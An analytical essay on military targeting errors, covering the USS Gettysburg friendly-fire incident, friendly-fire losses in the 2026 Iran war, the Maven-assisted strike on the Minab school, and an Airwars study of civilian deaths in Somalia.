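In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, although nearly all the usual safeguards were supposed to be in place. The cruiser directed air defence for the carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts, which had arrived about a week earlier to fight the Iran-backed Houthi rebels in Yemen. The jets carried friend-or-foe equipment, and a data link called Link 16 connected the ships and aircraft.

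That evening the carrier launched its first strikes on Yemen, which the Gettysburg had not helped plan. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the group. The air and missile defence commander had not fully approved the air defence brief for the carrier's aircraft, and the brief had not gone to every unit involved.

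Link 16 failed for about three hours after the launch. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the Americans had expected, so commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defence. This change surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who raised his concern with his superiors.

The cruiser had a poor picture of the sky by the time the jets came back. It had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and the radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. The ship's friend-or-foe system had failed repeatedly during the deployment, but the sailors on watch did not know it wasn't working. They also believed all friendly aircraft had landed. The system labelled two approaching jets "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew took them for missiles.

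The pilot of the first jet saw the Gettysburg launch a missile and assumed it was aimed at a drone. When the missile turned towards the jet, both crew members ejected and survived. A second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind another jet. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

The strike group's staff first realised something was wrong when their lawyer noticed friendly symbols on an object the ship had identified as a missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The ship had fired both missiles within about a minute, so a prompt order might not have prevented the second shot, but the delay meant that nobody had formally ruled out a third.

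The investigators concluded that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him, and that people at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy relieved him of command in January 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to a lack of joint training, "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and cohesion across the group. The summary omits the faulty equipment, which is odd, because Navy officers told reporters that the friend-or-foe software problem affected the whole fleet and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting faults in the Aegis system.

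Having one coordinating authority did not help here, because the ship with the authority knew less about the jets' movements than the carrier did. More automation might have helped. A program could have compared the carrier's list of aircraft still in the air with the tracks on the cruiser's screen and warned the crew that some friendly jets had not landed. It could also have warned them that the friend-or-foe data were unreliable. But a tool that took its positions from Link 16 and the friend-or-foe system would have repeated their errors, perhaps more convincingly. As in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the crew had to identify an aircraft quickly with little independent information.

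### Friendly fire in the war with Iran

The United States has lost at least four fighters to apparent friendly fire in the 2026 war, according to *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026). Three of them, all F-15Es, went down over Kuwait on 2 March, the third day of the war, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot them down during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

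Many people first assumed the missiles fired at the F-15Es came from the ground, but suspicion soon moved to a Kuwaiti F/A-18. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) repeats a Wall Street Journal report in which an unnamed American official says one pilot fired three missiles at the jets. A second official said this happened soon after Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace. Kuwaiti forces were already on edge because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before.

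The former pilot who described the identification procedure was puzzled by the incident because an F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft at close range. It was not clear whether the American jets had their transponders on. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) reports that three Iranian pilots told state television in June that they had flown two old F-5 fighters into Kuwait to attack an American base, and that their intrusion had caused the confusion. The pilots have an obvious interest in claiming credit, but their story would help explain why a Kuwaiti pilot was looking for enemy jets.

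The most recent loss came on 4 December, when an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz and its pilot ejected safely. In a preliminary assessment, Central Command blamed "incorrect targeting by another US aircraft" (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). Iran's armed forces said the other aircraft was also an F-16. An American official confirmed to the Associated Press that US forces had fired on the jet, but it was unclear whether anything hit it directly (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). The full investigation is still under way.

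AI does not appear in any of these accounts, so the losses are evidence about coordination, not targeting software. As in the Gettysburg case, enemy drones or missiles had appeared shortly before each loss, and friendly aircraft were flying in the same airspace. An unidentified contact is then more likely to be hostile, and waiting to identify it is more dangerous. A friendly aircraft whose transponder is not transmitting is therefore most vulnerable when the case for fast, automated engagement is strongest.

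If the preliminary finding holds, the F-16 case also shows that two aircraft from the same country can fail to coordinate, even without the barriers that exist between allies. Investigators would need to establish whether the two jets were sharing positions over a data link and what the attacking pilot's display showed. Two incidents in nine months are too few to tell whether faster targeting has made such mistakes more common.

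## What the 2026 war with Iran showed

American staffs relied heavily on AI in deciding what to strike in Iran. Operation Epic Fury, the American air campaign, began on 28 February 2026, and its main phase lasted 38 days. US officials confirmed that AI helped analysts process intelligence and identify possible targets, according to Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog. Defense One (2026) cites a Washington Post report that AI tools also helped plan bombing missions and assess the damage.

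### How fast the strikes came

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Forecast International's *The Naval Targets* (2026). Völkerrechtsblog gives nearly 2,000 for the first four days, and Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, gives 13,000 for all 38 days. Together, these totals imply that the pace fell to roughly 300 targets a day after the first day.

| Period | Targets struck, roughly | Average per day |
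|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Days 2 to 4 | 1,000 | 330 |
| Days 5 to 38 | 11,000 | 320 |

The pace fell by two-thirds after the first day and then barely changed, if the totals all count the same thing. They may not, because Breaking Defense calls the 13,000 both targets and airstrikes, and one target can take several strikes.

A steep drop after the first day would make sense if planners had prepared the opening attacks in advance, but also if the force had saved up its cruise missiles for that day. It's therefore impossible to tell from the totals how many targets were on a list before the war and how many the staff found during it. No official appears to have published that split. Central Command's list of initial targets, as Forecast International gives it, includes headquarters, missile sites and command centres, which analysts can study for years, but also ships and submarines,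 which move.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of potential targets, and a site can sit there for years before anyone proposes to strike it. Staff then have to update its file, which can take a lot of work. The pace of the opening attacks left them far less time for this than in past conflicts, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation.

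The campaign averaged about 340 targets a day. Checking that many, at the two person-hours per target assumed earlier, would occupy 28 people around the clock, about a third of the 83 needed for the first day.

None of these totals measures accuracy. US forces hit 13,000 targets, and that total would be the same whether 13 of them were wrong (one in 1,000) or 130 (one in 100). To judge accuracy, outsiders would need to know how many strikes the military later found to be mistaken and which of those targets software had proposed.

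The Pentagon's figures for Maven have the same limitation. Classified use rose 89 percent in a month, and peak daily use of its language models rose 4,425 percent, to about 45 times the previous peak. If the new peak was the 20 billion tokens a day mentioned earlier, the previous one was about 440 million. Much of that text could have been summaries of reports with no direct link to a strike.

### The tool that warned aircrews

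The clearest claim that AI saved lives in the war is about a tool that does not select targets. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told a Senate committee in May that his staff had data indicating the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" over the previous 60 days.

*AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) describes a tool that passes warnings about Iranian threats to the crews of Reaper drones and other aircraft. The original intelligence is Top Secret, so many crews could not receive it directly. Software bots convert the relevant part to the lower Secret level and send it to the cockpit or the drone's ground station within two or three seconds. By hand, this would have taken 20 to 30 minutes. People now supervise the bots without handling every message. A small team built the tool on the first day of the war.

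That makes one handover at least 400 times faster. Conley has not published his data, and any count of aircraft saved depends on a guess about what would have happened without the warning. Still, the claim is plausible, because a report on a mobile missile launcher may be useless after 25 minutes. A false warning usually only sends a crew on a detour, although a bot that passed on too much could expose a secret source. The speedup also supports the earlier evidence that moving information between systems causes much of the delay in military operations.

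### The strike on the school in Minab

The strike that did most to discredit American targeting came about an hour into the campaign, which began at 9:45 a.m. Iranian time. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that Iranian authorities reported the first strikes around Minab, a town in the south, at about 10:45. It was a Saturday, the start of the Iranian working week, and children were at the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school. The strike came so soon after the war began that the site was almost certainly already on a target list.

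The fullest account of how it got there is Bloomberg's September 2026 investigation, which draws on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. Erfan summarises the investigation, as does *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026).

The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2017 it appears to have had its own entrances and walls separating it from the base. A commercial satellite image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

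American databases continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, so the correction never reached the people who needed it. According to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, the DIA had historically paid more attention to China, North Korea and Iran's missiles than to Iran's navy, which used the neighbouring base. That may be why nobody reconciled the two records.

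Two people briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command worked out the coordinates for the strike from outdated DIA information (KSL, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*).

Maven's role is less clear. Staff used it to cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the school site as a target. This could mean that the software identified the building through its own analysis or only ranked an existing database entry. The second is more likely, since the database had listed the site for years. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab.

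Another safeguard did work. The platform on which staff develop targets contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Sources told Cohen, for the July CNN report *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The two accounts are compatible, because a program needs only a date to warn that a record is old, but it has to compare the record with recent pictures to detect that a barracks has become a school.

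Nobody responsible for preventing civilian harm reviewed the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the Pentagon's staff for this work cut by about 90 percent, leaving fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes the programme the Pentagon had given up, which was launched in 2022 and called for mapping civilians' locations in real time and analysing the risks to them in depth before an attack.

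Accounts of the strike differ. Newswav counts at least six precise hits inside the naval compound and one on the school. Erfan writes that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds, while Just Security describes three strikes.

### What the inquiries have found

Military staff finished the first two stages of damage assessment within a week, and these indicated that the United States was responsible. Associated Press (2026) reports that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the site of the school. After a notable strike, analysts, usually from the DIA, almost always carry out a third stage, in which they review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered that stage by early July. A US official told Cohen that the separate Pentagon investigation was meant to replace it.

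A general from outside Central Command led that investigation and submitted an initial version in April. Central Command has held the report since, although its own staff had chosen the target. Admiral Cooper said in May that the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). The official who spoke to Cohen attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. By late October the Pentagon had still not published the findings.

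The delay also affected the rest of the campaign. Investigators interviewed the people involved, but according to Cohen's sources, Central Command let only a handful of officers see their accounts. Other commanders were still launching strikes and could have used that information to avoid similar errors, as the "assess" step is supposed to let them do.

In September, a UN fact-finding mission on Iran reached a harsher conclusion, finding "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack (quoted in Anzalone's *UN Report*, 2026). "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The mission concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building, and it rejected the explanation that a missile meant for the base had gone astray. This is consistent with the reports of a mistake, because a crew can aim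 accurately at a building that its headquarters has wrongly labelled as military. The legal question is then largely whether the staff took the precautions the law requires.

YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) reports that the mission also examined a strike on a sports complex and homes in Lamerd, where an American missile that scattered tungsten pellets killed 22 people. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the same mission accused Tehran of crimes against humanity.

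President Trump first suggested that Iran was to blame. In July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake might have caused the incident, but also suggested, without evidence, that pictures of American missile fragments could be AI-generated. Cooper has testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

| Claim | Main support | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| An American missile hit the school | Fragments consistent with a Tomahawk, which only the United States is known to use in this war; the UN mission; leaked preliminary findings | Very firm, though Washington has not formally accepted blame |
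| The site looked civilian from above | Commercial satellite pictures from 2017 onwards | Very firm |
| The American target record was out of date | Unnamed officials speaking to several news organisations | Firm |
| Senior commanders bypassed warnings | Three unnamed sources, all speaking to CNN | Likely |
| Maven recommended the site | Bloomberg, as EconoTimes relays it | Uncertain, mainly because "recommended" is vague |
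| A person made the final decision | Petraeus's belief and the Pentagon's stated practice | Very likely, but no record is public |

David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said at a conference on 23 October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person had made the final call. His opinion is informed and probably correct, since Cohen's sources also describe senior commanders approving the strikes. But it establishes only that a person approved the strike, not whether that person knew how old the record was or had looked at a picture of the building.

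Leaked accounts of the preliminary findings agree with one another, which makes them more credible. In March a US official and another person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post (2026) that the initial investigation pointed to an American strike, probably caused by an error on the target list. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) also cite officials who said the United States was at fault. But some of these officials may be the same people, so the five news reports may not all be independent.

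Even the number of dead is unsettled.

| People killed at the school | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|
| 168 children and 14 adults | Iranian state media, cited by Cohen |
| At least 156, or 157 | The UN mission, according to YAC News and EconoTimes respectively |
| More than 150, including at least 123 children | Erfan, who takes the number of children from Bloomberg |
| At least 165 | OPB, in March |
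| At least 175 | The Intercept, in March |
| About 180 | Bloomberg Government, in May |

The UN's total for everyone killed is lower than the number of children in the Iranian figure. The UN total is probably the safest minimum because it comes from an outside investigation carried out months later.

### Bad data, skipped checks or trust in the software

Based on the reported facts, bad data, too little checking and reliance on the machine all contributed, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others, and they explain different parts of the failure.

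The outdated record explains why anyone proposed the school as a target. If the analyst's 2019 note had reached the main database, the school would probably never have been on the list. But any such database will contain old entries, and the targeting platform's designers evidently expected them, because the platform warned users to recheck them. Bad data therefore can't explain why nobody removed the school from the list before the strike.

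The bypassed warnings explain that much better. If Cohen's sources are right, commanders knew that some of the intelligence was badly out of date and went ahead. This is almost the opposite of automation bias, because people overrode the software's warnings. It is closer to the Vincennes case, where the correct altitude was on the screen and the crew did not use it. The main weakness of this explanation is that it relies on a few anonymous sources, who may have wanted to shift the blame to senior officers.

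The case against Maven is the weakest of the three. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Even if the code was not at fault, there may have been a problem with how people used it. If staff believed that Maven would detect stale intelligence, they had a reason to check less carefully themselves, and errors could go unnoticed. The public accounts don't show whether the people who believed this were the ones who vetted Minab, which would matter a great deal.

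Maven may also have contributed indirectly by making the pace possible. Without the software, a staff asked to process 1,000 targets for one day might have told commanders that it could not be done. Nobody has shown that Maven had this effect, and commanders under pressure could also have rushed a manual process.

The skipped checks were probably the decisive failure, because they were the last reported chance to catch the error and acting on the warnings required no new technology.

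### Whether a slower process would have caught it

More time would not have helped by itself, because the file would still have described a Revolutionary Guard facility whether an officer read it for two minutes or two hours. The record had been wrong for about nine years, and the United States could have corrected it at any point in that time.

A recent satellite image would probably have been enough, and checking one is quick. If an analyst needs ten minutes to find and study a current image of each site, 1,000 sites would take 167 person-hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. Analysts could have reduced this further by using the warnings to check the oldest records first. The method works only where a building's use is visible from outside, as it was in Minab. A clinic in an ordinary office block would be much harder to spot.

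Specialists in civilian harm might also have caught the error, because they would have asked who was near the base. Current and former officials told Allam that the abandoned policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed. But to review 1,000 targets in an eight-hour day, the one person left at Central Command would have had 29 seconds for each. Even the original team of ten, splitting the list, would have had less than five minutes per target. The team could have been effective only if it had worked through the list in the months before the war or concentrated on targets near homes, schools and hospitals.

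A slower process would have caught the mistake if people had used the extra time to check independent evidence. That time was easiest to allow on the opening day of the war, because the United States had started it and the school was a fixed building that posed no immediate threat.

### What Central Command changed afterwards

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and given AI a larger role in checking intelligence. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays a second Bloomberg report from September, describes dozens of changes that the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building's use is military or civilian. The military has added more open-source information about civilian activity, and staff must review and refresh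 planned targets more thoroughly before anyone authorises a strike.

Palantir says the new functions check for reasons to disqualify a target, including errors "that human review missed". In a hypothetical example, five targets on a list of 1,000 are wrong. The software flags four of those five and 5 percent of the correct ones, for about 54 flags in total. Reviewing each flag for two hours would take 108 person-hours, compared with 2,000 for the full list, and would leave one wrong target on the list instead of five.

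The open-source data are the most valuable addition, since they don't come from the record that was wrong.

But Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases. Unless a person corrects a wrong entry, it can return on the next list or reach another headquarters. The changes also add warnings to a system in which commanders had reportedly ignored earlier ones. Nobody has published how many of the opening day's targets carried an alert about old intelligence. If a dozen did, bypassing the alerts was inexcusable, but if most did, the alerts gave commanders little help in deciding where to look. The new software will fail in the same way if it flags too much.

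The obvious remedy would be a rule that nobody can approve a flagged target until a named person has recorded why the flag is wrong. The published descriptions of the changes include no such rule, and no results, such as the number of targets the new checks have removed. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that outdated intelligence could cause another such strike.

### Maven's early years in Somalia

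Minab is a single case, so it cannot show whether AI-assisted targeting harms more civilians overall. The monitoring group Airwars tried to address that question with older data in *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which examined American strikes in Somalia. The US military introduced Maven's image recognition at Baledogle airbase there in December 2017, according to Katrina Manson's reporting. Maven's developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia.

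The study compares alleged American strikes in the two years before Maven arrived with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts behind the last row of the table.

| Measure | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
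| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. One or two especially deadly strikes could produce a difference of 19.

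The rise from one strike in seven to one in five is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it is based on about nine harmful strikes before Maven and 31 after. If the true risk had stayed the same and strikes were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in four.

The biggest confounder is that earlier in 2017 President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which relaxed a requirement for near certainty before a strike. Looser rules would probably lead to more strikes and more civilian deaths per strike with or without AI. Part of the "before" period also fell under the new rules, so the comparison does not cleanly separate their effect from that of AI. The military may also have struck different kinds of targets, and local reporting of deaths may have improved.

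More fundamentally, the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so some of the 153 may have had nothing to do with Maven. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), the version that The Intercept published, acknowledges that other factors contributed and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role from enough cases. It concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support that modest claim, but they do not show that Maven caused the additional deaths, which a reader might infer from the headline. The Pentagon does not appear to have replied publicly to the study, although it could test the claim by comparing strikes that used Maven with those that did not.

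Shabibi also describes a strike in which Maven's role is known, from the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. While most American surveillance was watching his compound, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who later said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven correctly detected the vehicle, but if Barakat's account is true, the staff misjudged who was inside. They had only minutes to decide because the vehicle, unlike the school in Minab, had appeared in the middle of an operation.
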